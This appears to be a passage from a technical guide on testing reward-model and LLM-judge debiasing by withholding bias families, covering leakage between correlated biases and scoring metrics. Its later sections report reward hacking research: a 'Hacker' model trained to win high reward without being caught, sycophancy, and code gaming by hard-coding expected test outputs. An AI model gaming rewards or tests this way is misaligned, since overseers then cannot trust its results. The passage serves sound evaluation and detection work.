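Length is easiest to test in mathematics, where an answer can grow much longer and still be correct. For the length test described earlier, Fein and colleagues had a language model attempt each school problem 100 times, kept one correct and one incorrect solution, and then had the model expand the correct one. The incorrect solutions were on average only about 13 words longer than the concise correct ones, so length does little to distinguish those two. With open-ended questions, a longer answer may deserve a higher score. An answer about the benefits of exercise, for example, might be longer because it includes a useful warning about injuries.

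Length is also a confound in the other families, since citations, compliments and headings all add words. For every bias except length, Zhou and colleagues exclude pairs in which the worse response is more than twice as long as the better one. They apply this limit when they sample the pairs, before any rewriting, so rewriting can still widen the gap. Checking the lengths again after rewriting and using a tighter limit would be safer.

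Formatting features are often easier to remove than to add. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) took responses that already contained a pattern such as a list, bold text or an emoji, and removed it to make 200 pairs for each pattern. The two versions have the same content, so a model without the bias should pick each about half the time. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several aspects of quality separately, picked the list version 50.5% of the time but the bold version 98% of the time. The 50% target is right only if formatting doesn't affect quality. Lists can be the better format for how-to guides, so a team should use prompts where the layout makes little difference, or replace 50% with the rate at which people choose the list.

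Zhang and colleagues also measured how much data it takes to introduce a bias. They removed every example containing the pattern from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and then trained again with some extra pairs in which the formatted version was preferred. The table shows how often each model picked the formatted version.

| Extra pairs, as a share of the data | List | Bold |
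|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

In a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, roughly 100 extra pairs were enough to create a clear preference for lists. A similar number of stray pairs could distort a fold. Suppose a team withholds list formatting from training, but the model that wrote its sycophancy pairs tended to put the plain-spoken, winning answers into lists. The team would then be training the reward model to favour lists in the fold that tests for this bias. To prevent this, the team can count the lists among the winners and losers in every other family and balance the two.

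Sycophancy includes compliments and agreement. A compliment is easy to add or delete without changing the rest of the answer, but agreement is harder to separate because a good answer agrees with a user who is right. Fein and colleagues tested reward models with users who suggest a wrong answer and with users who suggest the right one. When the user suggested the right answer, the five reward models preferred it in 60% to 99.6% of cases, down from 100% without the suggestion. A test set with only mistaken users would miss these failures, and would give the highest score to a reward model that always preferred answers that disagree with the user.

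### Position

Testing a generative judge for position bias only requires swapping the two responses. JudgeBiasBench puts the better response first, then second, and counts the correct verdicts that become wrong. This detects a judge that favours the first response but misses one that favours the second, because the swap moves the better response into the favoured place. Starting half of the pairs in each order would detect both. Adding more responses makes the test harder. When Ye and colleagues gave judges three or four to choose from, most judges kept the same verdict less than half the time.

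Swapping the order of responses doesn't affect a reward model that scores them separately, so JudgeBiasBench reports no position result for reward models. Fein and colleagues instead vary the order of options within a single input, in two ways. In multiple-choice questions, they move the correct option through positions A to D and check whether the reward model picks it equally often. Their other test lists the options in running text, separated by commas, with the correct one first or last. Because this test has no letters, a preference for a letter such as C can't be mistaken for a preference for its position. The oldest of their five models strongly favoured the last multiple-choice option, while the newer ones consistently favoured at least one position.

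Training pairs for this version are easy to make, because a team can shuffle the options and keep the same correct answer as the winner. However, this bias may share little with a judge's position bias except the name. A judge compares two complete responses, whereas the reward model scores one text containing several options. A result for one bias is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a team should state which one it withheld.

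### Self-preference

Self-preference tests need answers to the same prompts from several source models, because a rewriting model can add a citation to a response but can't turn another model's response into one the judge wrote. The tests also have to separate self-preference from real differences in quality.

Ansari and colleagues do this with the comparison described earlier, in which different judges rank the same answer. For each judge $j$ and question $q$, they compute

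$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj},$$

where $J$ is the number of judges and $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to the answer written by model $j$. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, $D$ is 2.

Ye and colleagues make a similar comparison with scores. The language model Qwen2 gave its own answers an average of 7.64, while other models gave them 6.58. Ye and colleagues' summary measure ignores the direction of the difference, so ChatGPT gets an error of 8.9% for scoring its own answers lower than others did (5.21 against 5.72). *Beyond the Surface* (2025) replaces the other judges with a separate "gold" judgment of each answer's quality.

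Another solution is to compare only answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models. Two other models scored each answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Yang and colleagues then measured how often a judge picked its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that did not include the judge's answers. They also required each judge to choose the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality, since a judge that guesses at random would otherwise appear unbiased.

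Scoring with this method costs only about $78, but "equal" here means only approximately equal. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point limit. When three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues chose close cases for this check.

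For a reward model, the equivalent test is whether it favours particular source models. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, compare its scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. If models $O$ and $R$ have ratings $E_O$ and $E_R$, people should prefer $O$ with probability

$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_R - E_O)/400}}.$$

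Zhu and colleagues calculate the corresponding probability $\hat{P}(O)$ from the reward model's scores, and define the mismatch as

$$\frac{|\hat{P}(O) - P(O)|}{\max\big(P(O),\, 1 - P(O)\big)}.$$

For example, two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. If the reward model's scores imply that one of them wins 82% of the time, the mismatch is 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. Zhu and colleagues compared a version of Google's Gemma model with GPT-4o-mini and found mismatches from 0.16 to 0.64 across five reward models.

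They also provide a way to make training pairs. The two source models answer 20,000 prompts, and Zhu and colleagues add a constant to the favoured model's scores, chosen so that the average win rate agrees with the ratings. The adjusted scores determine which answer wins each pair.

Both the test and the training pairs depend on human ratings, which are themselves biased. The favoured source models had all gone through preference training, which may have taught them to write long or heavily formatted answers. If so, a self-preference fold built this way partly tests length and list formatting, unless the team matches the answers on both.

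### Sorting twelve biases into folds

Once the pairs exist, the team has to decide which biases to withhold together. The table sorts JudgeBiasBench's 12 biases three ways: by the feature that changes, by the mechanism that probably makes that feature attractive, and by where the benchmark injects it. Biases with the same entry in a column share a fold.

| Bias | Feature | Mechanism | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
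| Length | Amount of text | Apparent effort | In a response |
| Beauty | Layout | Apparent effort | In a response |
| Concreteness | Added specifics | Apparent effort | In a response |
| Authority | Added specifics | Signs of being right | In a response |
| Assertiveness | Tone | Signs of being right | In a response |
| Sycophancy | Tone | Pleasing the reader | In a response |
| Sentiment | Tone | Pleasing the reader | In a response |
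| Gender | Identity | Stereotypes | In a response |
| Race | Identity | Stereotypes | In a response |
| Bandwagon | Comments on the responses | Signs of being right | Around the responses |
| Superficial reflection | Comments on the responses | Apparent effort | Around the responses |
| Position | Order | Order | Order of the responses |

Sorting the test sets gives seven folds by feature, five by mechanism and three by place. The choice of grouping affects what a good held-out score means, for example when a debiased judge is no longer swayed by the invented citations in the authority test.

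If the team sorted by feature, it withheld authority and concreteness but still trained on assertiveness and bandwagon. The method may have learned from the latter two to discount unsupported signs that an answer is right. The good score then means the method can handle a new form of a familiar problem, which is useful but is weaker evidence that it can handle an unknown bias.

Sorting by mechanism removes assertiveness and bandwagon from training too, so a good score is stronger evidence that the method works beyond the biases it has seen. But the mechanisms are guesses. A citation might raise the reward because it looks specific rather than authoritative. In that case the most closely related bias is concreteness, which stays in the training data.

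Sorting by place puts all nine biases that appear inside a response in one fold. When that fold is held out, the method can train only on position and on comments around the responses. A bad score would then mean little, because the training data had so little in common with the test data, though a good score would be impressive. The grouping also depends on how a benchmark injects each bias. Ye and colleagues reveal a writer's identity in the instructions to the judge, whereas JudgeBiasBench puts it in the response, so the same bias would go into different folds.

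JudgeBiasBench's four categories nearly match the grouping by place, except that gender and race form a separate category. If a team used these categories as folds, one fold would withhold seven quite different biases at once, mainly because the same rewriting procedure produced them.

The tests for bandwagon, superficial reflection and position bias can't be used with a reward model, because the benchmark's versions require two responses in one input. The other nine biases form five folds when grouped by feature and four when grouped by mechanism. Grouping them by place gives only one fold, so holding it out would leave nothing to train on. A team could restore position bias by using the tests with reordered options, and could add a fold for bias towards particular source models.

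### Few broad folds or many narrow ones

The team could also give each of the nine biases its own fold. Narrow folds show which individual biases a method can handle, but they leave closely related biases in the training data. If the team withholds only sentiment, for example, the method still trains on flattering answers, many of which are also cheerful. Broad folds remove more of these related biases, so they come closer to testing how a method handles an unknown bias.

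A broad fold's average can hide opposite changes. Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model FsfairX and OffsetBias, a version that other researchers had trained further to reduce several biases. Formatting was not one of them. The further training reduced the preference for bold text from 95.5% to 77.5% but increased the preference for lists from 68.5% to 84.0%. If both were in a single formatting fold, the average would fall only from 82.0% to 80.8%.

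Narrow folds also require more training runs. With the six settings and three final seeds used earlier, pooled validation takes 36 runs for four folds and 81 for nine. Inner leave-one-out with shared models takes 48 runs for four folds and 243 for nine.

Broad folds take less compute but leave less training data. If each of the nine biases has 500 training pairs, withholding length, beauty and concreteness together leaves 3,000 pairs, while withholding one bias leaves 4,000. To compare the two designs fairly, the team has to limit the training set for every fold to 3,000 pairs.

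The test pairs should also be similarly difficult in every fold. Ye and colleagues found that biases had more effect on pairs from preference datasets than on factual questions, probably because the two answers in a preference pair are closer in quality. If the length pairs come from mathematics and the sycophancy pairs from ordinary chat, a method could appear to handle length better only because wrong answers in mathematics are easier to spot. JudgeBiasBench reduces this problem by drawing the pairs for all 12 biases from one dataset.

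For most teams, the best compromise is probably to withhold biases by mechanism and report each bias within the fold separately. This keeps the number of folds small without hiding changes like those in FsfairX. A team with spare compute can add a few narrow folds as a check. For example, it could withhold authority alone, then authority and assertiveness together, with the same number of training pairs each time. If the authority score is much worse in the second case, training on assertive answers helped the method handle citations in the first, and the narrow fold overstated how well the method copes with an unfamiliar bias.

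## Finding and limiting leakage between correlated families

Leakage occurs when the permitted data carry information about the held-out family, which can happen even after the team removes all of that family's pairs. For example, if length is the held-out family and the flattering responses in the sycophancy pairs are also the longer ones, a reward model that trains on the sycophancy pairs still learns something about length. Leakage makes a good held-out score hard to interpret, because the method may have trained on the withheld bias.

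Grouping biases by mechanism prevents some leakage, but not the kind that comes from accidental patterns in the data. Leakage can arise in four main ways: two features may occur together, one rewriting model may leave the same traces in every family, the irrelevant feature may always appear in the worse response, or the base model may already be debiased.

### Features that occur together

Suppose a reward model's scores follow

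$$r = q + 1.0\,\ell + 0.5\,f,$$

where $q$ is the quality of a response, $\ell$ is its length and $f$ is its amount of list formatting. Both features have a mean of zero and a variance of one. They are independent of quality, but their correlation with each other is 0.6 because lists tend to make responses longer. This reward model has two biases. One standard deviation of extra length adds 1.0 to the score, and one standard deviation of extra list formatting adds 0.5.

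In the fold that withholds lists, the team corrects for length by regressing the score on length and subtracting the fitted line. The slope of that line is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, \ell) = 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.30.$$

It is steeper than 1.0 because longer responses also contain more lists, so length gets the credit for part of the effect of lists. The corrected score is

$$r' = r - 1.30\,\ell = q - 0.30\,\ell + 0.5\,f.$$

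The team then tests for list bias by measuring the covariance between score and lists:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, f) = 0.5 + 1.0 \times 0.6 = 1.10, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r', f) = 0.5 - 0.30 \times 0.6 = 0.32.$$

Correcting for length left the list bias itself unchanged, even though the covariance fell by 71%. If two responses have the same quality and length, an extra standard deviation of lists still adds 0.5 to the score, as it did before the correction. The fall in covariance could be mistaken for strong evidence that correcting for length also helps with lists.

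More generally, let $a$ be the effect of length, $b$ the effect of lists and $\rho$ their correlation. The correction changes the covariance from $b + a\rho$ to $b(1 - \rho^2)$, while the effect of lists at equal length stays at $b$. If $b$ were zero in the example, the covariance would fall from 0.6 to zero, and the team would report eliminating a list bias that the reward model never had.

*Reward Bias Substitution* formalizes this point. It defines a reward model's reliance on each feature as that feature's coefficient in a regression on all the features together, and proves that subtracting one feature's contribution leaves the other coefficients unchanged. In the example, this means subtracting $1.0\,\ell$ instead of $1.30\,\ell$. The table compares the two corrections.

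| Quantity | Original score | Subtract 1.30 × length | Subtract 1.0 × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with length | 1.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Covariance with lists | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Effect of length at equal lists | 1.0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Effect of lists at equal length | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column shows the better correction, but finding its coefficient of 1.0 requires measuring lists, which is not allowed in this fold. A team that follows this rule ends up with the correction in the middle column. Its reward model then has the opposite length bias, scoring the longer of two otherwise equal responses lower.

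Rewritten test pairs can mislead the team in the same way. If adding one standard deviation of lists also lengthens a response by the usual 0.6 standard deviations, the correction reduces the average score gap between the two versions from 1.10 to 0.32. If the two versions have the same length, the gap is 0.5 before and after the correction.

Real correlations can be in an unexpected direction. For example, sycophantic responses can be shorter than others, even though compliments add words. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this on 14,375 open-ended responses from eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users had judged each poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), or about 20 words.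 When responses were instead classified by a separately requested yes-or-no verdict, the difference was only 15.0 characters, and its interval just included zero.

The link between length and sycophancy therefore depends on what the sycophancy family contains. The sycophantic version is probably longer if the family contains compliments, but it may be shorter if the family contains endorsements of bad behaviour, perhaps because disagreeing takes more explanation. The sign of the correlation matters. Suppose $f$ in the example were endorsement instead of lists, with a correlation of −0.6. The length correction would then change the covariance from −0.10 to 0.32, and the team would wrongly conclude that the correction had created the bias, when it had been there all along.

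Length can also correlate with assertiveness. Hedging takes words, so a penalty on length also discourages hedging. A team needs to measure these correlations in its own pairs, because they and the regression coefficients can change between datasets.

### Traces of the rewriting model

A model used to rewrite responses may leave the same patterns, such as certain openings or punctuation, in every response it edits. In Zhou and colleagues' training pairs, every response GPT-4o writes is the worse one, so signs of its authorship could help predict the worse response for nine different biases. A reward model can lower its loss by giving lower scores to responses with those signs.

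If GPT-4o had also written the test pairs, such a reward model could pass the authority fold without learning anything about citations. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini for the test pairs, which guards against this.

A team can check for traces of the rewriting model with a sham rewrite, in which that model rephrases some responses without adding any of the biased features. The team then scores the original and rephrased versions with both the debiased model and the control model. If only the debiased model scores the rephrased versions lower, it has probably learned to recognise the rewriting model's output.

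Another check takes less compute because it needs no reward model. The team trains a small classifier to tell winners from losers in the permitted pairs, using only surface features such as punctuation and common phrases, and runs it on the held-out pairs. If it picks the winners much more often than chance, the two sets of pairs share a cue that has little to do with quality. Identifying the cue may take further work.

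### A feature that always marks the worse response

The table shows how Zhou and colleagues' reward models performed after training on pairs in which the stylistic feature always appears in the worse response. The "ordinary" models were trained only on the original preference data.

| Reward model | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with features injected | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
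| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bias-aware | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias-aware | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |

A reward model that ignored the features would be about equally accurate on both kinds of pairs. The bias-aware models were 5.0 to 6.5 points more accurate when the features were present, so they were probably using the features as clues. All 18 existing judges and reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested made more mistakes on the edited pairs, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that Gemini's edits made the pairs easier.

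This is a serious problem for a rotation because a reward model trained on six stylistic biases arranged this way can learn to mark down anything that looks decorated. That one rule also works on the seventh bias, so the held-out bias sensitivity rate will look excellent.

JudgeBiasBench's gender and race tests partly check whether a reward model has learned to penalize every addition. They add an identity statement to the better response, whereas the training pairs put identity cues in the worse one, so a model that penalizes every addition should do badly on them. These tests make up only about a fifth of the pairs for reward models, so an overall rate of 9.3% could hide a much higher rate on them. A team that uses this benchmark should look at the gender and race results separately.

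Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, found a more extreme case of a model relying on how its data was arranged. They developed the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, a separate model that checks whether a generative judge's verdict is biased. Their length-bias examples paired a correct option containing only the final answer to a mathematics problem (2 tokens on average) with a wrong option containing a full solution (139 tokens). In their bandwagon examples, a made-up majority always favoured the worse option.

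Yang and colleagues trained one version of the detector on yes-or-no labels alone, and it was highly accurate on the original test set. When they rebuilt the length test so that the longer answer was always correct, this version's accuracy fell to zero. It also did badly on a rebuilt bandwagon test in which the majority was always right. It had apparently learned to favor short answers and minority opinions. Another version, trained on a stronger model's written reasoning as well as the labels, still did well on both rebuilt tests.

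Yang and colleagues trained on all their families together, so they did not run a held-out test, but their data suggests how a rotation could go wrong. In the length, bandwagon and sentiment examples, the option the bias favours is always wrong. If one of these families were withheld, a model could still learn that rule from the other two. Reward models may be especially prone to this, because they usually learn only from labels showing which response won.

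Reversing the arrangement is a good way to find such shortcuts, and some detectors pass the test. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier called the Auditor, which was trained to spot responses that exploit a reward model's weaknesses from the model's internal representations of them. Beigi and colleagues chose training examples partly by using the direction from a rejected response to the preferred one in that representation, which exploits tended not to follow. The Auditor could therefore have learned just to check this direction.

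The test for this used genuine responses that departed from the direction and exploits that followed it. The AUROC of a simple detector that used only the direction fell from 0.64 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The Auditor's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so it had learned more than the direction.

### A base model that already resists the bias

Some reward models resist a bias before any debiasing is applied. On the authority test, injected citations overturned 3.5% of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts, compared with 12.4% for GRM-Llama3-8B, another open reward model. Zhou and colleagues credit the Skywork V2 models' robustness to larger and more carefully filtered preference data. A base model can therefore resist a bias even if its developers never specifically trained against it.

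A team that starts from this Skywork model can learn little from an authority fold. The model judged about 311 of the 380 original pairs correctly, and the citations reversed about 11 of those judgments. Even a perfect method could prevent only those mistakes, so chance would strongly affect the result.

The control model can make the problem worse, because further training on ordinary preference data might bring back a bias that the base model's developers had removed. Suppose the bias sensitivity rate for authority is 4% in the base model, 12% in the control model and 5% in the debiased model. The debiased model is 7 points better than the control, but it may only have kept the base model's low sensitivity. The team has to report all three figures to distinguish this from new learning.

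Starting from a model with no preference training avoids most of this but lowers accuracy somewhat. Zhou and colleagues tested reward models built on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which were 79.3% and 83.1% accurate on the original pairs, respectively. Concreteness reversed 38.2% of the base version's correct choices and 18.9% of the instruction-tuned version's, while length reversed 31.8% and 38.2%. The choice of starting model can therefore make one fold look easier and another harder.

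### Measuring how much two families share

A family-by-family transfer matrix shows how closely families are related. The team trains against one family at a time and tests each resulting model on all the families. Write $b_j(0)$ for the control model's bias on family $j$, and $b_j(i)$ for the bias that remains after training against family $i$ alone. The transfer from $i$ to $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{b_j(0) - b_j(i)}{b_j(0) - b_j(j)}.$$

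A value of 1 means that training against family $i$ helps with family $j$ as much as training against $j$ itself, and 0 means it does not help at all.

Beigi and colleagues' experiments provide data for a small matrix of this kind, covering sycophancy, length and code gaming (passing a programming task's tests without solving the problem, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs). For each domain, they trained an Auditor against a "Hacker", a language model that learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. They then trained ordinary policies, using the Auditor to detect suspicious responses and reduce their reward. The table shows how these policies behaved.

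| Auditor's training domain | Sycophancy rate | Response length in tokens | Code gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

Applying the formula to these figures gives the transfer matrix.

| Trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
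| Length | 0.89 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Code gaming | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1 |

Sycophancy and length are closely related here. An Auditor trained only on length reduced sycophancy 89% as much as one trained on sycophancy. Code gaming is less closely related to them, and training on it helped with the other two more than training on them helped with code gaming.

The Auditors' detection performance follows a similar pattern. Auditors transferred between sycophancy and length with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, not far below the average of 0.82 within a single domain. When code gaming was either the training or the test domain, the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is random guessing.

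Attacks transferred differently. Before any Hacker training, the language model was sycophantic in 36.2% of cases. Training a Hacker on length raised this to 41.8%, while training one on code gaming raised it to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy also raised code gaming, from 4.2% to 28.3%. A rotation tests defences, so the defence figures are the better guide to which families belong together. However, the attack figures suggest that two families can be linked in ways a detector does not pick up.

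High transfer can reflect either generalization or leakage. The length Auditor may have learned a general sign that a response is exploiting the reward model, which is what a debiasing method should learn. Or the sycophantic responses may have differed in length from the honest ones, so that a length detector flagged them for their length alone. Beigi and colleagues drew the prompts for genuine and exploitative responses from the same distribution, but this does not ensure that the responses match in length. Repeating the comparison on length-matched responses would help separate the two explanations.

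Experiments on a generative judge's internal representations also suggest that biases partly overlap. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10. For each type of bias, Xu and colleagues found a direction in the judge's internal representation along which biased answers differed from neutral ones. Adding this direction while the judge processed a neutral answer moved its scores as if the bias were present. Xu and colleagues then replaced it with the direction for a different bias, at the same strength.

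| Bias under test | Shift from its own direction | Average shift from other biases' directions | Average shift from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bandwagon | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's social group | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Refinement | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The shifts are distances between score distributions, in points. Another bias's direction had 39% to 45% of the effect of the right one, much more than a random direction had. These biases seem to share part of their representation, but not all of it. If reward models are similar, a method that removes one bias's direction will probably weaken other biases too, even if it learns nothing general about quality.

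All four biases in this test were negative cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful or that an extremist wrote it. The shared part may therefore represent disapproval of the answer and might not extend to a bias such as list formatting.

### Remedies and their costs

Matching the two responses in each pair on length addresses the most common overlap. JudgeBiasBench's cap of 2.0 on the length ratio is loose because it allows a 190-word worse response to be paired with a 100-word better one. It also doesn't limit how much longer the better response can be. A team could instead require the final versions to be within 10% of each other in length. For sycophancy, if one version contains a compliment, the other could contain a neutral sentence of the same length.

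Strict matching reduces the number of pairs, and the remaining pairs may not be typical. A short compliment is easier to match than a paragraph of praise, so the matched set may contain milder flattery and make the bias look smaller than it is. If too few pairs remain, the team can use all the original pairs and regress the score gap on the difference in length. The intercept estimates the effect of flattery at equal length (0.5 in the earlier example). This takes almost no extra work but assumes that length has a roughly linear effect.

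Matching is also better than balancing when the feature belongs to the held-out family. Suppose lists are the held-out family, and in the sycophancy training pairs, half of the winners and half of the losers contain lists, but never both responses in a pair. The reward model then learns that lists do not predict the winner, which is how one would train against list bias. If both responses in every pair have the same amount of list formatting, the reward model learns nothing from them about whether lists predict the winner.

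The team should balance the pairs in the permitted families. For example, half of the authority pairs should have the citation on the better response, so that the reward model can't succeed by penalizing citations. Consistency training for language models uses a similar precaution, pointing the biased cue in a random direction. The team should also report accuracy separately for the two arrangements of test pairs. If a debiased model is 85% accurate when the citation is on the worse response and 65% when it is on the better one, it has probably learned to penalize citations.

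These pairs take more work to make. A good answer with a citation needs a real source that supports it, and someone has to check this because language models can invent references. A sycophancy pair needs a user who is right, so that the better response agrees with them. Testing both arrangements also roughly doubles the number of test pairs, unless the team accepts less precise results for each.

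To limit traces of the rewriting model, a team can use two or three models to write the training pairs and a different one to write the test pairs. Each model that writes training pairs should write the same share of every family's pairs. If one model wrote all the length pairs and another wrote all the sycophancy pairs, a difference between folds might reflect the models rather than the biases.

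Using several rewriting models takes more work, because models are good at adding different features, so each needs its own prompts and human check. In Zhou and colleagues' samples, Gemini failed most often at adding sycophancy, whereas GPT-4o added it in all 14 cases but added authority in only 12 of 15. Using several models also can't remove patterns that all of them share.

A transfer matrix for five families with three seeds each takes 15 training runs, plus the control models. Training small detectors on the base model's internal representations, as Beigi and colleagues did with the Auditor, would take less compute, although a detector's transfer may not match that of the debiasing method. Either way, the team sees results on families it will later withhold. It should therefore build the matrix with a simple standard method, not the one it is developing, and decide beforehand how much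 transfer would lead it to merge two families.

Merging families can change the conclusion. In Beigi and colleagues' data, withholding sycophancy while training on length gives a transfer of 0.89. Merging the two families and withholding both leaves only code gaming for training, and the transfer to sycophancy falls to 0.52. The lower figure is probably closer to the transfer for a bias that isn't closely related to any in the training data. But merging shrinks the training set, as any broad fold does, and the rotation then never tests whether training against length helps with sycophancy.

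The other remedies are therefore worth trying before merging the families. If the transfer between length and sycophancy disappears once the pairs match on length, the overlap was in the data, and the team can keep the families separate and use the matched pairs. If the transfer persists with matched pairs, a new rewriting model, and reversed pairs, the two biases probably share a mechanism. The team can then report results with the families separate and with them merged.

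## Scoring the folds and stating the uncertainty

At the end of a rotation, a team may have thousands of scored test pairs but only four or five families of bias. It needs scores for each fold and an estimate of how well results from so few folds generalize to a family outside the rotation.

### The bias sensitivity rate

The bias sensitivity rate measures how often an injected bias overturns a correct judgment. For test pair $i$, let $o_i$ be 1 if the model picks the better response in the original pair and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a_i$ be the same for the altered pair. Then

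$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\sum_i o_i\,(1 - a_i)}{\sum_i o_i}.$$

The rate excludes pairs that the model got wrong from the start, so a weak model doesn't look biased just because it makes many errors. But it also ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. If $b$ verdicts go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right among $N$ pairs, accuracy falls by $(b - c)/N$. The rate and the drop in accuracy can differ a lot, as they do for two reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested on 3,004 pairs.

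| Reward model | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 26.6% | 639 | 182 | 15.2 points |

The second model looks about twice as biased when measured by sensitivity rate and ten times as biased when measured by loss of accuracy. Any rewrite will flip some close verdicts in both directions, and half of these flips count as bias in the sensitivity rate. McNemar's test, which checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance, gives a p-value of 0.056 for the Skywork model, so its flips may be mostly noise.

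The rate can also make a model look better than it is. The bias-aware Llama model described earlier had a rate of only 9.3%, although it seemed to treat the features as signs of a worse response. Its accuracy figures imply that about 60% of its original errors disappeared once the worse response had the feature, and the rate does not count these changes.

Finally, the rate counts a pair as affected only when the verdict flips. If the gap between the two scores shrinks from 5 points to 0.1, the pair counts as unaffected, although a policy trained on those scores would receive a very different signal. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between the better and the worse response. Injection reduced it by 7% in the Skywork model (9.15 to 8.54) and by 45% in the other model (2.64 to 1.44). Comparing the models requires percentages because their scores have no common unit.

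### Accuracy on both kinds of pairs

A second approach splits ordinary test pairs by which response has more of the feature. Let $M$ be the set of pairs in which the better response has more of it, and $L$ the set in which the better response has less. With $y^+$ as the better response and $y^-$ as the worse one,

$$A_M = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{M} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x, y^+) > r(x, y^-)\big], \qquad A_L = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{L} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x, y^+) > r(x, y^-)\big].$$

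A reward model that favours the feature usually has a high $A_M$ and a low $A_L$. Correcting the model often raises $A_L$ but lowers $A_M$.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* uses this split to evaluate CIRM, which targets length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the wording of the prompt. For each feature, CIRM finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with the amount of that feature, and fixes them at their median value whenever the model scores a response. For the reward model FsfairX, the table compares CIRM with a fixed penalty per character and with a regression that subtracts the part of the score that length predicts, both of which correct only for length.

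| Version | Accuracy when the longer response is better | Accuracy when the shorter response is better | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.1% | 77.9% | 17.2 | 86.7% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 8.3 | 89.7% |
| Regression on length | 93.5% | 86.0% | 7.5 | 90.1% |
| CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 17.2 | 86.8% |

The two length corrections traded a loss of 1.7 points on one subset for a gain of 7 to 8 on the other. CIRM's developers present its improvement on both subsets as an advantage, but each gain was only about 0.1 points. CIRM avoided the trade-off here mainly because it changed very little, as the tuning had selected fewer than 0.1% of the model's neurons.

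CIRM's result for paragraphs was worse. In GRM, a smaller reward model, accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.7% when the better response had more paragraphs, but fell from 90.7% to 89.6% when it had fewer. FsfairX's accuracy changed in the same way (93.2% to 93.7%, and 75.6% to 74.9%). Both models relied slightly more on paragraph count after a correction meant to reduce that reliance, while their overall accuracy rose. But the evidence is weak, because as few as two or three changed verdicts in each model could explain the drops.

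An average can also change much less than the scores behind it. RM-Bench has an easy part, where the better response is more stylish, and a hard part, where the worse response is more stylish. The regression on length cut FsfairX's accuracy on the easy part from 88.4% to 59.6% and raised it on the hard part from 49.8% to 80.1%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, even though the model had gone from favouring stylish answers to favouring plain ones.

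Ordinary pairs differ in more than one feature, which weakens this split. The length penalty doesn't use exclamation marks, but it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 71.1% to 77.3% on pairs where the better response had fewer exclamation marks, possibly because those responses were also shorter. In a fold that withheld exclamation marks, this gain could be mistaken for generalisation. Balanced counterfactual pairs are therefore better for the main score.

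### Reduction relative to a control model

The main score for a fold is the reduction in bias relative to the control model. If $b_k$ is any measure of bias on held-out family $k$, the reduction is

$$\Delta_k = b_k^{\text{control}} - b_k^{\text{debiased}}.$$

The measured reduction in bias depends on the choice of control. Zhou and colleagues started with a generative judge whose bias sensitivity rate was 26.9%. Their full training process lowered the rate to 10.8%, an apparent reduction of 16.1 points. But the same process without any bias-aware data lowered it to 20.7%, so the data accounted for only 9.9 points.

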